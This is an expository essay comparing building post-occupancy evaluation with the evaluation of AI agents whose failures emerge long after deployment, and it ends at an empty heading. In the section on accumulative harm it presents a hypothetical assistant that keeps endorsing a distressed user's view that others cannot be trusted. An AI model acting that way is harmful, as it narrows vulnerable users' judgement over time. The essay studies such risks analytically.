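# Evaluating AI systems whose consequences emerge long after deployment: lessons from building performance studies

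## Buildings, AI agents and feedback that arrives late

Building performance evaluation is the study of how buildings work once people use them and how far their performance departs from the design. It usually covers energy use, comfort, light, noise and how well a building suits the activities inside it. Researchers have done such studies since the 1960s, and they keep finding that evidence about a design decision arrives years later, mixed with the effects of weather, tenants and management. Developers of AI agents now face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools and changing files, records or other things in the world. Some of an agent's mistakes show at once, but others may show only months later, when the people who tested the agent are already busy with its successor.

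### From energy model to meter reading

A design team predicts a building's energy use by calculation or computer simulation. The inputs include descriptions of the walls, windows and heating, cooling and ventilation systems, a standard weather file for the location, and assumptions about when people will be present and what they will switch on. The *Plan of Work* (RIBA, 2020), the Royal Institute of British Architects' standard sequence of project stages, places this work early. The client's brief should include measurable targets, such as metered energy use. Energy modelling begins with the concept design, and further engineering analysis follows as the design develops. The team applies for building regulations approval before work starts on site, so the energy figure used to obtain approval is calculated before the building exists.

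That figure often comes from a compliance model, which is a calculation made under standard assumptions to show that a design meets regulations, rather than a forecast. The modeller need not believe that the future occupants will behave as the standard assumes. *Ten questions regarding buildings, occupants and the energy performance gap* (Mahdavi and Berger, 2024) compares the figure with the fuel economy that a car maker declares, which is measured with the road and speed fixed, while real consumption depends on who drives the car, how far and on what surface. Clients and commentators nevertheless treat such figures as predictions.

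The performance gap is the difference between a building's predicted performance and its measured performance in use. Most of the literature concerns energy, where measured use exceeds predicted use more often than it falls below it. The size of the gap depends on which prediction the analyst starts from, so van Dronkelaar, Dowson and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of the Energy Performance Gap and Its Underlying Causes*, distinguish the gap against a compliance model from the gap against a model intended to describe actual performance. Mahdavi and Berger list eight possible contributors, including builders departing from the drawings, unusual weather and occupants keeping unexpected hours. Two of the eight are measurement problems, namely poor metering and poor records of what occupants did. De Wilde and Park (2025), in *Quo Vadis, energy performance gap?*, hold that some gap will always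 remain and call a certain amount of it natural.

At handover, the builder passes the finished building to the client. Clients normally expect designers and builders to leave then, and seldom ask or pay them to follow the building into use, according to *The Soft Landings Framework* (Way and Bordass, 2014), a guide to keeping project teams involved for up to three years afterwards. Yet engineers cannot finish commissioning many buildings, which means setting up and adjusting their systems, until those buildings have been through the full range of weather and operating conditions. If a client takes over an office in April, the heating may not have to cope with a hard frost until the following January, and the first full year of meter readings will not be complete until the following April at the earliest. In Metropolis' *Going Beyond the Punchlist*, Andrea Love of the architecture firm Payette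 says, "By the time you get to occupancy, the team has moved on." *Insights from Building Performance Evaluation Studies* (Bordass, 2025) finds "hand over and walk away" written into standard procedures and contracts, so an architect who wants to return has to do so outside the normal service.

Mark Way, an architect and co-author of the Soft Landings guide, once returned to a building that his firm had designed for a pharmaceutical company. He borrowed an ordinary office and worked there while the staff moved in. The staff did not understand the automatic solar blinds, and the presence-detecting lights switched too readily, which Way noticed before the users did. He had not made this kind of observation in thirty years of practice.

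### Post-occupancy evaluation and its origin

A post-occupancy evaluation (POE) is a study of a building's performance after people have moved in, usually combining meter readings, an inspection and an occupant survey. *The Evolution of Post-Occupancy Evaluation* (Preiser, 2001) distinguishes POE from technical tests of structure or machinery, which compare a system with an engineering standard regardless of who occupies the building. A building can pass all these tests and still suit its users badly. A complete POE needs at least a document review, a walk through the building, a user survey and an energy audit, according to *Embedding building performance evaluation in UK architectural practice and beyond* (Stevenson, 2019).

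Accounts of the method's origin usually include *Dorms at Berkeley*, a 1967 study of student housing at the University of California, Berkeley, by the architects Sim Van der Ryn and Murray Silverstein. American universities were then planning to spend billions on new dormitories. Van der Ryn and Silverstein talked to residents and observed their habits in detail. According to Metropolis, they found underused common rooms, inflexible private rooms and housing cut off from the rest of campus life. They proposed a more varied, mixed-use design at an estimated two-thirds of the cost, a prediction that only a finished building could test. Their diagnosis has lasted better than that estimate: "There is no feedback channel between planning assumptions and building use."

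Metropolis's claim that this was possibly the first formal POE is weak. In *The Uses and Boundaries of Post Occupancy Evaluation*, Rabinowitz counts it as one of the founding works, along with British research on offices, published in 1965, and on schools, published in 1972. Nobody used the term POE yet; Americans wrote of environmental analysis and the British of building appraisal. In 1965 the British architects' institute also added a feedback stage to its plan of work, under which architects would inspect their buildings two or three years after completion. According to Stevenson, the stage carried no fee, and the institute dropped it in 1973. Systematic British evidence on new non-domestic buildings came only with the Probe studies, which began in 1995.

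### How developers test an AI agent

Pre-deployment evaluation means the tests that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI system before release. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In a typical agent benchmark, the tester gives the agent a written instruction, some tools and a copy of a working environment, such as a software repository. The agent works until it stops or uses up its budget. A program then compares the end state with the required one, and the headline score is the share of tasks the agent passes.

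The end state of a run records little of what an agent did. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that only answers single questions does not keep a goal over time or act directly on outside systems, whereas an agent's intermediate plans, tool calls and stored notes can have effects of their own. They therefore recommend scoring the process as well as the outcome, for example by counting how often the agent breaks a constraint along the way. Evaluators can score the process from the trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps in one run. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), many failures, such as faulty reasoning and neglected tools, are visible in the trajectory but not in the final output. A single accuracy figure also hides differences between runs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) favours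 separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and warns that rising benchmark results do not show that errors have stopped compounding.

The short length of tests is a further limit. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *ReLiveGym* that people already leave agents unattended for days to months, while earlier tests of how agents time their actions in a changing environment lasted minutes to hours. Their test replays several weeks of real news, market data and social media posts on a simulated clock that advances only when the agent waits. In one of its eight tasks, the agent watches a prediction market for four weeks and must raise an alert before the price moves. A fixed formula scores each action by its content and timing.

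The longer test window exposed behaviour that would not show up in an afternoon. On two tasks that required a web browser, agents that set their own sleep timers sometimes went entire days without doing any meaningful work. On every task, differences between repeated runs of the same model in the same configuration accounted for the largest share of the variation in scores among the five strongest models. Some of that variation comes from chance in individual decisions, but Jin and colleagues trace part of it to habits that persist through a run, such as repeatedly sleeping too long. One good run is therefore weak evidence about how the next will go. Because the test replays recorded events that stay the same whatever the agent does, it also cannot show harm that arises when customers, colleagues or markets respond to the agent.

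### Four routes to slow failure

Slow failure is harm or loss of value that starts at or after deployment, when a system enters real use, but becomes visible only much later. An agent can fail slowly in at least four ways.

Faults can build up in the code or records that an agent leaves behind. For example, if an agent that maintains a customer database swaps day and month in some dates, later tasks may use those dates to compute and store renewal deadlines, and each new record will look orderly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) documents the start of such a process within single runs. In software engineering tasks, 40.4% of steps that directly followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. This difference probably overstates how much one error causes the next, since errors also cluster on tasks that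 are hard throughout. According to AI judges, of the runs that contained a mistake, 69.5% never recovered to solve the task, and in 38.5% the agent never flagged the error in its written reasoning. A database stays in use after a run ends, along with any errors the run left in it.

People may change how they use an agent even if the agent stays the same. Many companies require a person to approve consequential actions, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that this step can decay into a "rubber stamp". For example, a clerk might check every supplier payment against its invoice in the first week and, after several hundred correct ones, start approving them unread. The agent still makes errors at the same rate, but more of them reach the bank. A pre-deployment test with a fresh, attentive reviewer shows only how well the approval step works in the first week.

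An agent can also fail because the organisation around it changes. For example, an employee might build an agent that answers colleagues' questions from a folder of company policies, then move to another department. The agent loses access to the current folder and keeps answering from an old copy. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026), which concerns agents that employees build themselves, describes how lost data access, outdated sources and the lack of a responsible owner can make an agent unreliable without stopping its output. The people who rely on the agent may have no access to logs or permission histories, so the failure can stay hidden until it is too late to repair the damage.

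Finally, a latent fault can stay hidden until a rare condition exposes it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recounts how an airline's chatbot told a customer that passengers could claim a certain refund within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's actual policy ruled out refunds after travel. The answer was wrong from the start, but the error surfaced only when the customer had flown, asked for the money and been refused. Anyone who read the same answer but never claimed would have given the airline no sign of the error. The chatbot is a borderline case of an agent, since it gave information and changed no records, but an agent that issued refunds could have the same fault. The paper argues that tests of calibration, which compare a system's expressed confidence with its accuracy, would catch such failures. The tests would catch this one only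 if their questions included refunds after travel or something similar.

A tester can in principle find a latent fault before release by recreating the rare condition that triggers it. Inattentive reviewers and owners who have left are harder to recreate, because they are part of the deployment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* argues more generally that the same model on the same task fails differently in different configurations, and that a more capable model may not fix the failure.

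### Lag, confounding and the basic study designs

Feedback lag is the time between a design decision and the first usable evidence of its effect. If an architect decides a building's window area two years before handover, and the first full year of readings ends one year after handover, the lag is three years. By then the architect has probably made the same decision for several other buildings.

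Confounding occurs when a design's effect on a measured outcome is mixed with the effects of other influences. At a public health school in Washington designed by the firm Payette, metered energy use was 10 to 15% higher than predicted. Love told Metropolis that the main cause was more people using the building than the designers had assumed, and that the prediction matched once they adjusted the model for the extra occupants. The explanation is plausible, but the team adjusted the model after seeing the measured energy use, and a different change to the inputs might also have closed the gap. Similarly, if a software company adopts a coding agent in the same quarter that it hires ten experienced engineers, it will have trouble telling how much each contributed to a fall in defects.

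Researchers have a few standard tools against confounding:

- A control group is a set of people, buildings or sites that does not receive the change under study and so indicates what would have happened without it.
- In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who receives the change, so that the groups differ otherwise only by chance.
- In a natural experiment, some outside event or rule, such as a regulation that applies from a certain date, divides the cases in a way that resembles a lottery.

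A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that expresses the uncertainty due to chance. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. These intervals do not account for confounding, so a badly confounded estimate can still have a very narrow interval.

None of these tools shortens the lag. A randomised trial that follows its subjects for a month gives a sound answer about one month.

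### Where the comparison is loose

A building stands for decades and, as Bordass observes, outlasts the time horizons of the people who create it. Developers replace an AI model within months, so a three-year POE-style study would often report on a model no longer in use. A deployment is more like a building, because the code and records the model produced, and the approval routines staff built around it, may remain in use after the model is replaced.

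Most buildings are one-offs or belong to short series, while many copies of a single AI model run at once, so a fault in the model can appear in thousands of workplaces on the same day. Copies also make evidence easier to gather. Jin and colleagues could test several agents on the same recorded weeks, whereas an engineer cannot heat the same building through the same winter twice. However, energy models are based on the physics of heat, and a designer who learns the true weather and occupancy can correct the inputs and calculate again. Agent developers have no comparably settled theory for predicting from a benchmark score how an agent will perform after a year of use.

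## Why delayed and confounded feedback hides errors

Designers rarely wait for evidence, so a mistake can spread before anyone can see it, and it may still be hard to see once the evidence arrives.

### How far a mistake spreads before the first result

If a team finishes a new design every d months, and usable evidence about each design arrives L months later, the team completes about L/d designs before it can judge the first. For example, with a new design every 2 months and a 12-month delay, the team finishes designs in months 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and learns in month 12 how the first one performed. If that design rested on a mistaken assumption, and nothing else prompted the team to drop the assumption, six designs now share the mistake.

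A fix takes just as long to test. If the team changes its approach in month 12 and the change is also wrong, the next six designs will carry the new error. In ten years the team finishes sixty designs but gets only about ten chances to try a change and see the result. A faster team that finishes a design every month, with the same lag, repeats a shared mistake in twelve designs and still gets only about ten chances. This calculation is crude because some faults show early and dissimilar designs will not share every fault.

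Online platforms have very high ratios of this kind. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from the companies that run these platforms. According to the participants, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months, although the companies care most about results over quarters or years. Even at 10,000 a year, a company would start about 5,000 experiments while waiting for one six-month outcome.

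### When the tests themselves run late

Testers can add to the lag if they cannot afford difficult tests. Companies and governments run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether an AI system could, for example, help someone develop a weapon. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled how late such tests might give warning. They rank dangers on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their example, and let AI systems climb one point per time step. Testers cannot observe the true level. They know only the most severe danger that some test has detected. If systems have reached level $y_t$ and the warning threshold is $y^*$, the chance that every test above the threshold has missed is

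$$P(\text{miss}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

where $r(u)$ expresses how sensitive the tests are at level $u$.

With a threshold of 5 and a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the chance of a miss by level 10 is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%. If money for harder tests runs out and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the exponent shrinks to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. Yet the average lag falls from 1.5 time steps to 1.27, because it covers only the crossings that the tests detect, and the less sensitive tests miss many that would otherwise have been detected late. An organisation that judged its tests by how promptly they had caught past problems would wrongly conclude that the tests had improved.

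A follow-up, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), replaced some of the invented numbers with data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, AI agents can complete. That length doubled about every seven months in the data, and the cost of running a test task roughly doubled each time the task's length did. Bova defined a full evaluation as one whose tasks range from those the system solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time. The simulation then cut the budget, dropping the hardest tasks first. The warning was due when systems could complete tasks that take a person $2^{20}$ seconds, about 12 days.

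Bova compared two ways of reading the results. With a weighted score of tasks solved, which resembles ordinary benchmark practice, the warning came late when the budget was tight and sometimes never came. A logistic curve, an S-shaped line fitted to success rates at different levels of difficulty, showed no such lag, because it extrapolates from the tasks the budget covered to those it did not.

However, the logistic curve had an advantage in this comparison because Bova generated the simulated results from curves of the same shape. A real system might do well on two-hour tasks and fail abruptly on two-week ones. The case against the weighted score depends less on how the results were simulated. A score based on the tasks a tester can afford to run will tend to understate progress once the hard ones become too expensive.

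### Errors that cancel

Evidence that arrives on time can still mislead when two effects offset each other. Suppose designers predict that an office will use 100 kWh per square metre a year. A control fault makes the heating and cooling run against each other, which adds 30. The tenant has filled only some of the desks, which removes 25. The meter reads 105. A gap of 5% looks like success, so nobody investigates, and the designers copy the control scheme into their next building. Two years later the tenant fills the remaining desks and the reading climbs to 130. The building's managers will probably blame the new arrivals, because nothing else has changed.

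A single reading gives only the total in the equation gap = fault + circumstances, and many pairs of numbers add up to the same total. Here the fault adds 30 and the empty desks subtract 25, leaving a gap of 5, but a sound building in a slightly cold winter would show the same gap. An engineer who knows about the empty desks can include them in the model, which then predicts 75 and reveals the gap of 30. However, someone has to ask for that calculation while the meter reading still looks normal.

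Owners might instead investigate every gap above a fixed size. Suppose that an owner of many such buildings sets the limit at 10, and that circumstances alone shift readings up or down by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 20. About 14% of the buildings with the 30-unit fault will not be investigated, and about 62% of the sound buildings will be. If one building in five has the fault, only about a quarter of the investigations will find it, and an owner who has paid for several fruitless ones may stop investigating.

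The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent. Based on tests before release, a company expects its accounts agent to make 100 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices. In use, the agent also misreads invoices in one foreign currency, which adds 30. A clerk who knows the suppliers corrects 25 payments before they go out, so the monthly report shows 105 wrong payments. When the clerk retires, the figure rises to 130, and the company looks for the cause in the replacement's work.

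Past errors are easier to check in software than in a building. If the company kept the invoices and the agent's original entries, it can count the errors the agent made before the clerk corrected them, or run the same invoices through the agent again. But as with the empty desks, the company will only check if it has a reason to.

### Harm without a single bad event

Effects can also cancel across people. If ninety of a hundred users of an AI assistant each gain one point on a well-being scale and the other ten each lose nine, the average does not change. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that averages can hide a harmed subgroup in this way. They add that searching for subgroups can itself produce unreliable findings. If a researcher checks enough subgroups, some will look harmed by chance.

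The paper concerns harm that builds up through repeated use, even though a reviewer would not reject any single response. In its hypothetical example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. In each reply, the assistant acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. But over many sessions it keeps endorsing the same interpretation, and the user may find it harder to consider alternatives.

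Li and colleagues use the term trajectory neglect for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, and they give three reasons for it. Such harms are hard to see because a gradual loss of independent judgement produces no single output that someone could copy and inspect, as they could a dangerous answer. They are hard to attribute because, when a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the isolation may be causing the use, the use may be causing the isolation, or both. They are hard to measure because the researcher must choose an outcome, a follow-up period and a baseline, and decide how large a change matters.

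Li and colleagues stress that none of this makes repeated use evidence of harm. Repetition can strengthen learning, useful advice often changes what people believe, and studies of AI companions report momentary relief from loneliness. Anyone who alleges harm therefore has to name an adverse outcome and examine how AI use relates to it. Researchers can use the comparison with social media to identify mechanisms to look for, but it does not establish that chatbots have the same effects.

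Their case is strongest against the inference that a system is safe for sustained use because testers found no unacceptable reply in a sample. They acknowledge the objection that long studies cost a lot and may delay useful systems. In response, they propose matching the evidence to the system's role, so that a persistent personal adviser needs much more of it than a tool for one isolated task. A developer would still have to decide what to do while waiting for that evidence, and the usual answer is to measure something sooner.

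### Early measurements as substitutes

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome they cannot yet observe. Doctors, for example, may judge a cancer drug by tumour size before they can judge it by survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, turned the practice into a method with explicit conditions. The researcher needs two sets of data. In an experiment (E), some people receive a change and others do not, and the researcher records early outcomes S and background characteristics X but cannot yet see the late outcome Y. An older body of observations (O) contains S, X and Y, but need not record who received the change. From the older data the researcher estimates the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome among people with given early outcomes and background:

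$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\; X=x,\; O\,]$$

The estimated long-run effect is the average difference in this index between people in the experiment with and without the change, after adjustment for background. With two early outcomes, a randomised experiment and a linear index, the calculation reduces to

$$\hat{\tau} = \gamma_1\,\Delta S_1 + \gamma_2\,\Delta S_2$$

where each $\Delta S$ is the measured effect on an early outcome and each $\gamma$ is that outcome's regression coefficient in the older data. Athey and colleagues use the example of smaller school classes, with mathematics and reading scores as early outcomes and graduation as the late one. To put invented numbers on it, suppose each extra point in mathematics goes with 0.4 percentage points more graduates and each extra point in reading with 0.3. If smaller classes raise the scores by 5 and 2 points, the predicted gain in graduation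 is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 percentage points.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same background in the experiment, who receives the change has nothing to do with how they would otherwise fare. Random assignment secures this.
- Surrogacy: once the researcher knows the early outcomes and background, knowing who received the change adds no information about the late outcome. The early outcomes must therefore capture the change's whole effect.
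- Comparability: people with the same early outcomes and background have the same distribution of late outcomes in the experiment and in the older data.

Athey and colleagues prove that these two data sets alone cannot test the assumptions. If surrogacy fails and the late outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data do not rule out any value for the true effect. If the outcome has both limits, as when it records whether someone graduates, the researcher can at least calculate bounds on the effect.

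Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomised trial of a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, which had followed participants for nine years. They hid the later results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters there and from data on 13,725 people at three other sites. The full trial had found that the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points over 36 quarters. Estimates from the six-quarter index came close to the long-run results, with standard errors 35% smaller. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of programme. The researchers could check the index only because nine years of results already existed, and they hope to build a library of indices validated in the same way.

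Comparability is the most awkward assumption for AI developers because their systems change faster than job training does. An older data set with one-year outcomes must come from a system at least a year old. If a developer releases a new version every two months, it learns the link between early and late outcomes from a version six releases back and applies it to the newest.

A surrogate can also predict a change in the wrong direction. Suppose a company sells an agent by annual subscription, and in past data each extra visit in a customer's first week was associated with a renewal rate 2 percentage points higher. A new version raises first-week visits by 1.5, so this surrogate predicts a 3-point rise in renewals. But the customers are coming back to repair half-finished work, and a year later renewals are down by 4 points. A second early measurement, the share of tasks that customers accept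 without rework, might have given warning. Suppose an index combining both measurements adds 1 point to predicted renewals for each extra visit and 0.5 points for each percentage-point rise in acceptance. If acceptance has fallen by 9 percentage points, the predicted change is 1 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −3 points. Athey and colleagues make a similar argument about clickbait advertisements, which attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Measuring time spent on the seller's website helps to identify them.

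Such reversals have happened. According to a study that Sigerson and colleagues cite, when Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, users put more effort into refining their queries, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Facebook removed several quality terms from its post-ranking formula for a random group of users. The group was more active by most measures after one month, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

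Most workshop participants nevertheless thought reversals were rare and suspected that published accounts overstate their frequency because reversals are interesting. Sigerson and colleagues cite 200 Netflix tests in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) breaks these results down and reports that 79% of the changes the surrogate index would have launched also passed at two months, while the index caught only 65% of the changes that passed at two months. Overall agreement could still be high because most tests produced no significant result at either two weeks or two months. Two months is also a short time in which to detect failures that develop slowly.

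The size of an effect is more likely to change over time than its direction. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first but by 2.5% later. On the music service Pandora, the effects of extra advertising were in some cases more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Sigerson and colleagues concede that systematic evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, and usually reserve their longest experiments for the most important changes.

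Confounding can make a surrogate misleading. People with plenty of free time use a service heavily this week and are still using it next year, so heavy use predicts loyalty even if more use does not cause it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how this kind of confounding can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises early engagement and so appears to improve retention, but actually reduces it. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also treats unobserved confounding as a limit of the original method and proposes a way around it. The workshop participants preferred to learn the link between early engagement and retention from past experiments, but few companies have run enough long experiments to do this.

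Even a well-founded surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team aims at it. One participant described a team that finds a link between users' activity on day 7 and on day 60, and then sends them a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but the link to day 60 no longer holds.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome later used to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within the next six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors who see the warning give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the pressure never falls and the records show a false alarm.

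Suppose a hospital alarm flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors prevent 40 of those crises, so 20 patients deteriorate. The alarm now appears to be right 20% of the time, down from 60% in tests before deployment. A hospital that switched it off for inaccuracy would lose the warnings that let doctors prevent those 40 crises. In a 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that such an effect might contribute to the poor results of a widely used sepsis model in an external validation, though they do not show that it did.

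A prediction can also bring about the outcome it forecasts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. Hospital policy reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, its estimate drops to 0%.

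In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when a harmful model will keep its good score. In their main example, a hospital has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and now treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they are expected to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit.

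In a hypothetical example, 70 of 100 patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Of 100 patients with fast tumours, 50 survive with treatment and 30 without. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Before the policy withholds treatment from patients with fast tumours, the AUC is about 0.60. Afterwards, 20 more of these patients die, and the AUC rises to 0.70 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

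Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that how to interpret a rise or fall in the score depends on which patients doctors treated before and which patients the new policy selects.

| Patients the new policy treats | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises after deployment | If the AUC falls after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
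| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The table holds in a simplified setting, where the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated everyone the same way, and the mix of patients stays constant. In that setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated (its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies) both before and after doctors start to act on it, it has not changed anyone's outcome. Either it altered no treatment, or it altered treatment only where treatment made no difference.

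The missing evidence can be impossible to recover. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. If doctors expect a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and a mistaken prediction looks the same in the records as a correct one. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* extends the concern to predictions that did not change the outcome. If the patient would have died anyway, the prediction was right, but withdrawing life support still prevented anyone from finding that out.

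Both effects can occur outside medicine. Suppose engineers predict that an office will overheat, so the architect adds external shading. The office stays cool, and the client may conclude that the shading was a waste of money. Or suppose an AI agent ranks sales enquiries and staff never call the people at the bottom of the list. The ranking then looks excellent because those people buy nothing.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend judging the model by patients' outcomes instead of its accuracy, ideally in a randomised trial comparing clinicians with and without access to it. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but warn that they can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

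### Why experience teaches so little

Long practice may not protect architects and developers from these traps. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) describes the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind settings for learning, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked ones, where it is absent or biased. Hogarth's example of a professional in a kind setting is the meteorologist, who finds out the next day whether it rained. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that predicting rain also does not affect whether it falls. The radiotherapy model operates in a wicked setting, because each new set of records makes its rule look better.

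Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar position in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, although Kahneman's research tradition had concentrated on the errors of expert judgement and Klein's on its successes. They agreed that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has been able to learn its regularities through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. They considered medicine and firefighting fairly predictable, but long-term political events and the future prices of individual shares essentially unpredictable. People can still develop skill when there is some uncertainty, as in poker, where even a good player often loses a hand.

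Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise say that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback. Many professions lack it. *Expertise*, a set of notes on decision-making in business, observes that recruiters and admissions officers typically do not see how their choices turn out. Even a recruiter who follows every new employee's career does not learn how the rejected applicants would have performed.

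By these criteria, buildings are a fairly predictable environment with very poor feedback. The physics of heat does not change between projects, so an architect who regularly saw the results of past decisions could probably develop sound intuitions. Mark Way was surprised by the blinds and lights after thirty years in practice, as one would expect of an architect who had seldom had the chance to see such results.

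Agents may be worse placed. A developer who discovers that one model tends to sleep too long between actions may find that the next model behaves differently. Better feedback would then help mainly with patterns that persist across models, such as a reviewer's attention fading after hundreds of correct answers. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argued from Hogarth's distinction that engineers should build kind systems.

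People also misread feedback when they have plenty of it. In experiments that John Sterman of MIT published in 1989, participants ran a simulated supply chain for beer in which orders took weeks to arrive. Participants paid too little attention to the beer they had already ordered and kept ordering more, so shortages turned into large surpluses. Many participants blamed erratic customer demand, but demand had risen only once and then stayed level.

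Delayed feedback can also cause automatic controllers to make errors. *When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device* (2026) reports a simulation of auctions in which a budget controller receives spending data late. Average overspending was 0.5% with no lag, 40% with a lag of 1 in the simulation's units, 382% with a lag of 10 and 1,573% with a lag of 50. In a related set of runs with much less tight budgets, overspending still reached 107% at the longest lag. The paper presents the results as evidence of the direction of the effect, not of its size in real use.

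A team that maintains an agent could make the mistake Sterman described when it corrects the agent. Suppose a refund agent is too strict, and complaints take three months to reflect any change in its instructions. The team loosens the instructions in January, sees no improvement, and loosens them again in February and March. In April complaints begin to fall, and the corrections seem to have worked. But the instructions are now three steps looser than they were before January's change, and the cost of the excess refunds will not appear in the accounts until summer.

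## Comparing what was predicted with what was measured

Some of the damage from late feedback is avoidable if someone goes back to the old prediction once the results are in. For a building, this takes the design calculation, a year of meter readings and one line of arithmetic. If P is the predicted energy use and M the metered use,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{M - P}{P}$$

An office that uses 150 kWh per square metre against a prediction of 100 has a gap of +50%. *Magnitude, Causes, and Solutions of the Performance Gap of Buildings* (2019), a review of 22 studies, reports that some analysts divide by the measured use instead, which makes the same gap 33%. Such differences make mistakes easy, and the review seems to contain one. It lists a set of offices audited by University College London with a calculated electricity use 1.71 times the measured use. Menezes, Cripps and colleagues also cite an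 audit by that university in *Predicted vs. Actual Energy Performance of Non-Domestic Buildings*, but they put measured electricity use in offices 60 to 70% above the prediction. If both figures come from the same data, the review has probably inverted the ratio.

### An average with a wide spread

Van Dronkelaar and colleagues gathered published figures for 62 non-domestic buildings. Measured energy use was 34% above the prediction on average, with a standard deviation of 55%. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the buildings would have gaps between −21% and +89%, and roughly one in four would use less energy than predicted. The true distribution is probably lopsided, since a building's energy use can be five times the prediction but cannot fall below zero.

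With 62 buildings, the standard error of the average is 55/√62, or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 48%. But the buildings were not a random sample, and researchers may be more inclined to write up a school that uses twice its predicted energy than one that matches the prediction.

The spread matters more to a designer than the average does. Multiplying every prediction by 1.34 would remove the average error, but measured use across offices with a corrected forecast of 134 would still have a standard deviation of 55. Van Dronkelaar and colleagues also estimate the effect of each main cause on energy use: 20 to 60% for uncertain specifications in the model, 10 to 80% for occupant behaviour and 15 to 80% for poor operation. Any one of these could produce a 34% gap alone, so the estimates do not show how much of the average gap each cause explains.

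Some buildings, however, use less energy than predicted. In Great Britain, energy certificates for homes in the two worst bands, F and G, predict 50% more energy use than the meters record, according to seminar slides from the Oxford Energy Network (2025). Metered use hardly differs between bands C and G. The figures cover gas-heated homes without solar panels or electric cars. People in draughty houses may heat fewer rooms, or the certificates may assume worse walls than the houses have, and the meter readings are consistent with either explanation.

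### What a compliance model leaves out

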